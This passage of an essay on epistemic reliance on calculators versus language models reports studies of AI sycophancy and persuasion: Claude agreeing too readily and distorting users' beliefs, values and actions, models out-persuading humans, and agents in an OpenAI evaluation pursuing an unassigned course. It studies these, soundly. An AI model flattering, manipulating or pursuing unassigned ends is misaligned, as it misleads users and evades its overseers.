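Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran a similar test with an AI assistant, described in "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial" (2026). They used questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents.

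The researchers used hidden instructions to control whether the assistant answered correctly. People who used it were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Payment and feedback improved their scores but didn't remove the effect. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows how people respond to a mistaken assistant, not how often any particular model makes mistakes.

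So people accept wrong answers from both kinds of machine, and few people think a calculator decides anything. The two experiments used different problems and measures, so they can't show which machine people trust more. To find out what fluent language adds, researchers could give one group a wrong answer as a bare number and another the same number with a few sentences of plausible working.

Not checking a calculator is usually reasonable, because calculators are rarely wrong if the user presses the right keys. If a source gets a proportion e of its answers wrong and the user catches a proportion c of those errors, the proportion of wrong answers she accepts is

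e × (1 − c).

Suppose a user catches one error in five. This is harmless with a calculator that is wrong once in a million answers, because she would accept fewer than one wrong answer in a million. With a source that is wrong 5% of the time, the same habit is harmful, because she would accept 40,000 wrong answers in a million.

Calculators have faults too. *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) reports that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998, because of how it stores large numbers. Some early Pentium chips divided certain numbers incorrectly, which a mathematician discovered when his results came out wrong. Once engineers know about such a fault, they can work out which inputs it affects. A developer can retrain a language model that has made a mistake, but it is much harder to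 list the other questions on which it would make the same mistake.

### Checking a sum and checking an argument

A person can check a calculation quickly without repeating it. For 17 × 23 = 391, rounding both numbers to 20 gives 400, so 391 is about right. The answer must also end in 1, because 7 × 3 is 21. A third check is to add up each number's digits until only one is left. The digits of 17 add up to 8 and those of 23 to 5, and 8 × 5 is 40, which reduces to 4. The digits of 391 add up to 13, which also reduces to 4.

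The tests catch different mistakes. If she copied the answer as 931, it would pass both digit tests but fail the estimate. If she copied it as 381, it would pass the estimate and the last-digit test but fail the other digit test, because its digits reduce to 3. These checks take little effort, but according to LaCour and colleagues, earlier studies found that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it.

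A user can also do the sum again, preferably on another machine. This works because the most likely mistake is a slip of the finger, and she probably won't make the same slip twice. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a slip and the slips are independent, the chance of slipping on both is one in 10,000, and the error would go unnoticed only if the two wrong answers matched. Tanswell and Berg quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark about computer proofs that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who still has doubts can run the program on another machine.

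Repeating a question to a language model is less informative. Sampling changes the wording, and sometimes the answer, but every run uses the same parameters. If the model learned a common misconception from its training text, it may repeat the error in every run, in different words. Another company's model may have learned the same misconception from the same websites. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning of possible error, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems.

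When Jackson asked GPT 5.1 whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the book as it was, its answers differed between runs. The book changes if the number was already there, because removing it then deletes the original entry. One answer left out this case, and another included it only after a paragraph of conditions wrongly presented as enough to rule out any problem.

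Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In one of Jackson's examples, the task is to choose true or false for each of N statements so that a formula comes out true. There are 2ᴺ combinations, or more than a billion for 30 statements. Finding a combination that works may take a long search, but checking one takes a moment. Code and citations are also fairly easy to check, because a programmer can run the code and a reader can look up the citation.

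Jackson thinks this helps less in practice than one would hope, partly because many users don't bother and partly because an answer can mislead by what it leaves out. On the undergraduate software course he taught in autumn 2025, students insisted that a programming framework lacked features that a quick web search would have turned up. He also reports that almost 80% of the students seem to have ignored advice against using an automated coding tool, which then broke the framework, apparently without their noticing. Jackson calls these observations personal reflections, and wrote them before he and his colleagues had analysed the results of the course.

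An omission is hard to spot because nothing in the text is false. An assistant that advises a user to take a job might get the salary and the commute right but never mention that she would lose her pension rights. Rereading the advice won't reveal the omission. She would need her own list of things that matter, and many people ask for advice because they don't have one. Some open questions, such as what she ought to value, also have no answer she could look up afterwards.

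### Proofs that a machine wrote

Tanswell and Berg argue that checking a language model's mathematical reasoning is harder than it seems, although mathematics should be the easiest place to check because a proof sets out every step. They start from a dispute over a proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published in 1977, which showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. A computer had checked too many cases for a person to go through, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a complete proof.

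A proof from a language model doesn't have this problem if it is short enough for a mathematician to read. But checking it makes the mathematician what the writer Cory Doctorow calls a "reverse centaur". A centaur's human head directs a horse's body, so Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person who directs a machine, such as a chess player who uses a computer to prepare for matches. A reverse centaur is a person who supports a machine that leads, such as a driver who has to watch a self-driving car for hours in case it makes a mistake. People are bad at watching for errors like this, and they get worse at it as errors become rarer.

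Experts also have shortcuts for checking proofs that work less well when a language model wrote the proof. Some studies suggest that mathematicians reviewing a colleague's paper look at the overall idea and whether the methods suit the problem, though eye-tracking studies suggest that they read line by line. In either case, they know where people tend to go wrong, and they can read the routine parts quickly because a competent mathematician rarely makes mistakes there. A language model might make a mistake anywhere, in prose that reads like an expert's.

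Tanswell and Berg add that even a perfect record wouldn't be enough, because a model learns from a finite number of examples. They borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an imaginary operation that gives the same results as addition until the numbers get very large. If nobody has tested sums that large, a model that had learned quus would look exactly like one that had learned to add. A model could also have learned that 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof.

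One objection is that people also learn from a finite number of examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way, while language models already behave in ways nobody expected. But if experience justifies trusting people, more experience with language models could justify trusting them more, even if it never justifies certainty.

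Someone who reads a Sinclair calculator's program can work out what it will do with numbers nobody has ever entered. She doesn't have to guess from past cases whether it adds or follows another rule that gives the same answers in those cases. Researchers can see all of a language model's parameters, but so far they can't read them in this way.

One way around the problem is to have another program check the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean verify every step, but only if the proof is in a formal language. A language model can translate it. Tanswell and Berg object that the translation may be wrong. If Lean then rejects the proof, the error may be in the translation rather than the original.

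The objection has less force when Lean accepts a proof. Suppose a mathematician writes a ten-line statement of a theorem in Lean, and a model produces a 5,000-line proof. She has to check that her statement and the definitions it uses mean what she intends. Lean checks the proof, however the model produced it. This is close to ordinary reliance on a calculator, because people have specified in advance exactly what counts as a correct answer, which nobody can do for a question like "Should I take the job?"

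### Instrument reading or testimony

Philosophers distinguish learning something from an instrument and learning it from someone's word. Someone who reads 20 °C on a thermometer relies on an instrument, while someone who is told the temperature by a neighbour relies on testimony. Ernest Sosa compared the two in "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" (2006). Sanford Goldberg has argued that they differ because a speaker is someone whose own thinking we can assess. We can criticise the neighbour for carelessness, such as guessing or not looking properly, but we can't criticise an inaccurate thermometer for that.

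A calculator's answer is an instrument reading. We have good reason to trust it because people designed the calculator for a narrow job and tested it on that job. A language model's answer looks more like testimony, because it comes in sentences, often with reasons, and the user can ask a follow-up question. But testimony normally comes from someone who means to inform us and has something to lose by misleading us. Tanswell and Berg argue that a language model cannot write in good faith, because good faith requires intentions and they think it reasonable to suppose that models have none.

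Treating the answer as an instrument reading is also difficult, because an instrument's error rate is useful only if we know what range of uses it covers. Suppose a model answers 98% of school mathematics questions correctly but only 70% of questions about local planning rules (invented figures). The first figure would mislead someone asking whether they need permission to build a garage. A thermometer's maker can print its range on the packaging, but the range is harder to specify for a chatbot, which accepts any question.

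A user can sometimes avoid the choice. If an assistant quotes a planning rule and links to the council's page, she can open the page and rely on the council instead. The assistant has then only helped her find the rule, so it doesn't matter whether its answer was testimony. This works only if she opens the page and the assistant hasn't missed a later amendment.

If a language model did form intentions and meant to inform its users, its answers might count as testimony. Users could then reasonably criticise it for carelessness, and not only complain that it was inaccurate. But this wouldn't by itself make its answers safer to rely on, because people who mean well are often wrong, and liars form intentions too.

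### Whether the machine has to decide

Two simpler cases help show which of these effects depend on deciding. Suppose the pupil with the coach problem finds a book containing the setup, the arithmetic and a clear explanation of the answer. The book decides nothing, but if she copies the solution out, she gets no more practice than she would with a language model, and she will probably miss any misprint. If her older brother does the homework for her instead, he decides in the full sense how to tackle the problem, and she learns just as little.

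The loss of practice therefore depends on how much of the work the helper takes over, not on whether the helper decides. A helper that handles a wider range of problems can take over more of the work. A language model is like a book of solutions to almost every problem, including new ones, which makes it much easier to stop practising altogether.

A system can produce errors without making decisions. A book's misprints, a calculator's faults and a language model's made-up claims all mislead people who don't check. Readers often take good prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This is fairly reliable with people, who usually need some knowledge to write a convincing page about planning law, but it is unreliable with a language model, which can write equally well when it is wrong.

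Giving a language model tools removes a chance to check its output before it takes effect. If the software around a model lets it book the coaches itself, the school may have paid for three before anyone notices that the teachers need seats. But a spreadsheet that sent its results straight to the coach company would cause the same problem. The danger comes from connecting an output to an action. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can likewise overheat a house without deciding to.

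Relying on a language model for a recommendation does seem to involve deciding, at least in Moor's broad sense. Suppose the school asks an assistant to find the best coach company, and it compares five and recommends one. It has to give some weight to price, safety and punctuality, and the school may not know what those weights were. A magazine's list of recommended companies doesn't show its weights either, but its editors chose them, whereas possibly nobody chose the assistant's. The school can't check the recommendation properly until it has worked out how much each factor matters to it.

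## Handing over questions of value

The school that asked an assistant to recommend a coach company can decide for itself how much price and safety matter, or it can ask the assistant that too. A woman with a job offer can use a calculator to compare two salaries, but not to ask whether pay should matter more to her than time with her children. She can type that question into a language model as easily as a sum, and she will usually get an answer.

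### When a track record is enough

In Moor's terms, the standards for advice about priorities are fuzzy, while those for betting on horses are clear. A horse either wins or loses, so a tipster soon builds up a record. Suppose he picks the winner in 40 out of 100 races with eight runners each, when guessing would pick 12 or 13. It hardly matters that he can't explain how he does it, and if he kept losing, good explanations would do little to make up for it. His reasons would matter only if nobody had kept his record or people had grounds to distrust it.

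A professor can't build a record of correct grades in the same way, because there is no agreed list to compare hers with. Anyone who wants to know whether she grades well has to look at her reasons for individual grades. A career choice is even harder to check. A woman who takes a job never finds out how her life would have gone if she had turned it down. The job may also change what she wants, so that ten years later she judges her choice by standards she didn't have when she made it.

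The user is left with the reasons the model gives for its advice, but these may not describe how it reached that advice, just as its account of adding 36 and 59 did not describe how it did the sum. The reasons can still be useful, since a good reason for taking a job is good wherever it comes from. But the user has to tell the good reasons from the bad ones, and she may have asked for advice because she found that difficult.

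### Weizenbaum's prohibition

Weizenbaum thought that people should keep some decisions for themselves however good computers became at making them. In 1976 he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but added that they can also flip coins in very sophisticated ways. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a passage in which he wrote that computers might even reach "correct" decisions, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

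He argued that computers are outsiders to human affairs, much as a person can be an outsider to another culture, and that an outsider's bases for a decision must be inappropriate. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat a bacterial infection even though it never has one.

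Moor also complained that Weizenbaum didn't explain what he meant by "bases". If he meant a computer's internal workings, we regularly judge other people competent without knowing theirs. If he meant the justifications it could give, those might be excellent, ranging from detailed legal precedents to a superb theory of justice. This was only a possibility in 1979. A language model can now write pages of precedents in seconds, though it may invent some of them.

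Weizenbaum had another objection, which Moor's reply doesn't answer. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA could imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was startled by how deeply they became involved with it. When psychologists suggested using it for therapy, he called this cheating. According to *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023), his reason was that a therapist has to understand the client's situation, and a computer can't. Good advice wouldn't remove this objection, because a client who felt better after a session could still complain that nobody had understood her.

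Moor could count being understood by a person as one of the benefits to weigh. The case for human therapists and judges would then depend on how much people care about being understood, and a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. Weizenbaum wanted a prohibition that no such gain could outweigh, but the argument about outsiders doesn't establish one. In 1979, he gave computer scientists a minimal rule, "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." This rule alone wouldn't keep computers out of courtrooms, because people are allowed to judge one another.

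### Moor's maxims and his limit

Moor considered three general rules and rejected them all. One was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer could competently tell someone which shoe to put on first each morning, but her life would be worse for it. However, if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people, the lives it saved would matter more than anyone's wish to make those decisions themselves.

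Another rule was that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor objected that some work, such as a long space flight, is so boring or dangerous that it might be better to accept slightly worse decisions from a computer than to make people do it. His example of self-driving cars counts against the remaining rule, that people must always be able to override a computer.

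Moor preferred to ask, in each situation, whether using a computer would serve our values better. On this view, people can also be wrong to keep a decision instead of handing it over. But the question makes sense only if we already have values to serve, so Moor accepted one limit, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. His examples of basic values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge other decisions by these values and have nothing further to judge the values by. We therefore couldn't show that a computer was competent to choose them, because we would have no standard for assessing its record or its justifications.

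Moor thought this limit would exclude very little, since our basic values "remain fairly constant" and people rarely decide to change them. But the limit covers priorities, so it excludes more than he suggested. Suppose the woman scores her two options out of 10, with these invented figures.

| | Pay | Time with her children |
|---|---|---|
| New job | 8 | 3 |
| Present job | 5 | 7 |

If w is the weight she gives to pay and 1 − w the weight she gives to time, the new job comes out ahead when

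8w + 3(1 − w) > 5w + 7(1 − w)

which means when w is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. If she tells an assistant that her weight is 0.5, it can work out that she should stay, and the priorities are still hers. If she only asks whether to take the job, the assistant can ask what matters to her or explain how the answer depends on it. But if it simply recommends the new job on these scores, its advice fits her priorities only if she gives pay a weight above 0.57.

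A strict reading of Moor's limit would rule out much ordinary advice. A more workable reading lets a computer suggest priorities as long as the person decides whether to accept them. This reading protects her only if she notices the suggestion and thinks about it.

Suppose she asks an assistant about work every week for a year, and each answer gives pay slightly more weight than she does. She could reject any answer, and the assistant never decides what her values should be. Yet her weight for pay might move from 0.5 to 0.6, and she would then take a job she would have refused a year earlier. A ban on deciding people's values would not prevent this change. Moor's general test may not detect it either, because she would use her new values to judge whether the assistant had served her well.

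Such a change isn't always bad. Conversations with friends also change people's priorities, and she may have learned that she had underrated the security that money brings. But she has to notice the change before she can ask whether she has good reasons for it, and noticing would be easier if she had written down her priorities at the start. Moor said that people must keep asking whether a computer's decisions serve their values. To deal with gradual change, they would also have to ask how its advice is changing those values.

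### What people hand over

Researchers have only begun to measure how often this happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to make value judgments that weren't really their own or to act against their values.

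Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead him about his suitability for other work, or get him to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment he actually values. It might also draft a cover letter that leaves out his real motives, and he might send it unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and had a Claude model rate the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgments, an example of "moderate" is "tell me if I'm a good person", and an example of "severe" is "I only trust your ethical guidance".

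| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic reports that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software or about education and careers. It concludes that Claude wasn't pushing people in a particular direction. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer.

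Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no sign of users adopting value judgments that weren't their own. But their method could detect this only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed slowly may never recognise it.

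They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They did so less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their values, but still more often than average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Questions of value lack a track record, and users' approval is therefore a poor substitute for one.

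The figures are rough. The Claude model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, they couldn't observe a change that takes a year. They suggest that small distortions compound, as when people "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades, but they didn't test this. They also don't treat deferring to someone as harmful in itself. Whether deferring to a doctor is bad for a patient, for example, depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests.

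### How far a conversation can move someone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

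The models moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table gives the equivalent figure for each group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

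The lead seems to come from how much the models write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12.

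Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at telling when a persuader was making things up. These findings are a problem for Moor's recommendation to judge advice by its reasons where standards are fuzzy. Asking for more reasons may make an adviser more convincing without helping the user judge whether it is right. She might do better to ask for the two most important reasons and check them.

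In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to a model raised it by about 21p.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared. If ten conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, a person would move 19 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up this way. They also studied opinions on policy, not basic values, and instructed the models to persuade. The experiments therefore show how much a model can help someone who wants to influence people, but not how it usually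 affects a person who asks for advice.

### Four advisers

Suppose the woman with the job offer consults a coin, a printed table, a language model and a friend, and gets the answer "take the job" from each. She had chosen heads to mean accepting, and the coin comes up heads. The table, from a careers booklet, lists "accept" or "decline" for each combination of pay rise and commuting time. The friend thinks about the offer and decides what to recommend. The model may also decide in Moor's broad sense, if it compares the options, but whether it forms intentions is open to dispute. If it matters to her whether an adviser decides, comparing these four should show where it matters.

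As with the pupil's homework, how dependent she becomes depends on which parts of the decision she hands over, and a coin, a friend and a language model can take over different amounts. Before she tosses a coin, she has to think of the options herself, and if the result disappoints her, she may learn something about what she wanted. A friend may get tired of her questions and tell her to make up her own mind. The model can suggest the options, compare them and write her resignation letter at any hour.

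Deciding makes more difference to the kinds of error she faces. If she adds that the new job is close to her sick mother, the friend and the model can take this into account, unlike the coin and the table, because they evaluate the options and so decide in the broad sense. Advisers that decide aren't necessarily right more often. A table based on what happened to thousands of people might well do better than a friend who weighs everything badly. An adviser that responds to what she says may also respond to the wrong things, such as her obvious hope of hearing "yes". Sharma and colleagues found that when conversations with Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, the most common reason was that Claude agreed with them too readily.

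Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments make influence easier to separate from deciding. They tested models with and without limits on the length and speed of replies, and the limits removed the models' lead in persuasion over trained debaters. It would be strange to say that the models decided only when they could write long, fast replies. A leaflet packed with claims might also persuade the woman, though it decides nothing. Trust matters too, and she may give most weight to her friend. The persuaders and participants in the experiments were strangers, so the models' lead might not hold against someone she knows well.

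Whom she can hold accountable depends mostly on which person or company is behind the advice. If her friend secretly tossed a coin and presented the result as a considered opinion, she could blame the friend even though nobody had evaluated the job. She could complain to the booklet's publisher about the table, and to the company that runs the model about its answer. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which would leave no basis for challenging it. That is a reason to make the company answer for its model whether or not the model decides. Whether the model decides matters when she wants to blame the model itself. Her friend could have thought about the offer but chose not to, and blaming a model would make sense only if something similar were true of it.

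An adviser might also pursue a goal of its own. The friend may want her to leave town so that he can rent her flat. A coin and a table have no goals, but people can build theirs into a table. A recruitment agency that earns a fee for every hire could print "accept" in most of the boxes. She could discover this by reading the whole table, because its answers stay the same when she raises doubts. A friend with a hidden motive can find a new argument for each doubt, and so can a model that a company has instructed to fill the job. In such cases it matters a great deal whether the adviser can choose what to say next to serve a goal.

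For the woman, it may make little difference whether that end belongs to the model or the company, since she could take the same job either way. It matters more to whoever has to correct the problem. A regulator can ask to see a company's instructions, but if an end emerged during training, there may be no instruction to find. AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation have pursued a course of action nobody assigned, though this doesn't show that they had ends of their own.

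Training a model on users' approval might produce an unwanted end of this kind, since users often approve of conversations in which they give up their judgment. Sharma and colleagues ran a limited test with 360 artificial prompts. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and a program trained partly on human preferences picked the best one. The share of answers that took over the user's judgment changed little, so the program didn't discourage such answers or strongly encourage them.

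### When the answer is only computed

A critic could say that none of this should matter much, because a computed answer can affect a person's life as much as a decision can. A person could be refused a loan because of her SCHUFA score, even if nobody at SCHUFA had considered her case. In December 1969, the United States set the order of its military draft by drawing dates of birth from a glass jar, without evaluating the young men themselves. Some of those whose birthdays came up early died in Vietnam.

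The critic is right about the size of the effects. People decided to hold the lottery, but no one decided that a man born on 14 September should go before one born a day later. The woman will move to the same town whichever of her four advisers she follows. So we have no less reason to worry about what people do with a system's output when the system only calculates.

But two answers with equally large effects can call for different precautions. Statisticians found that in the 1969 draw, birthdays late in the year had come up early too often, apparently because officials hadn't mixed the capsules properly. Officials fixed this by changing the procedure for the next draw. The woman can likewise check a printed table by reading it. If an adviser adapts its arguments to her doubts, she also needs to find out what purpose those arguments serve, and she can't rely on the adviser alone to tell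 her.
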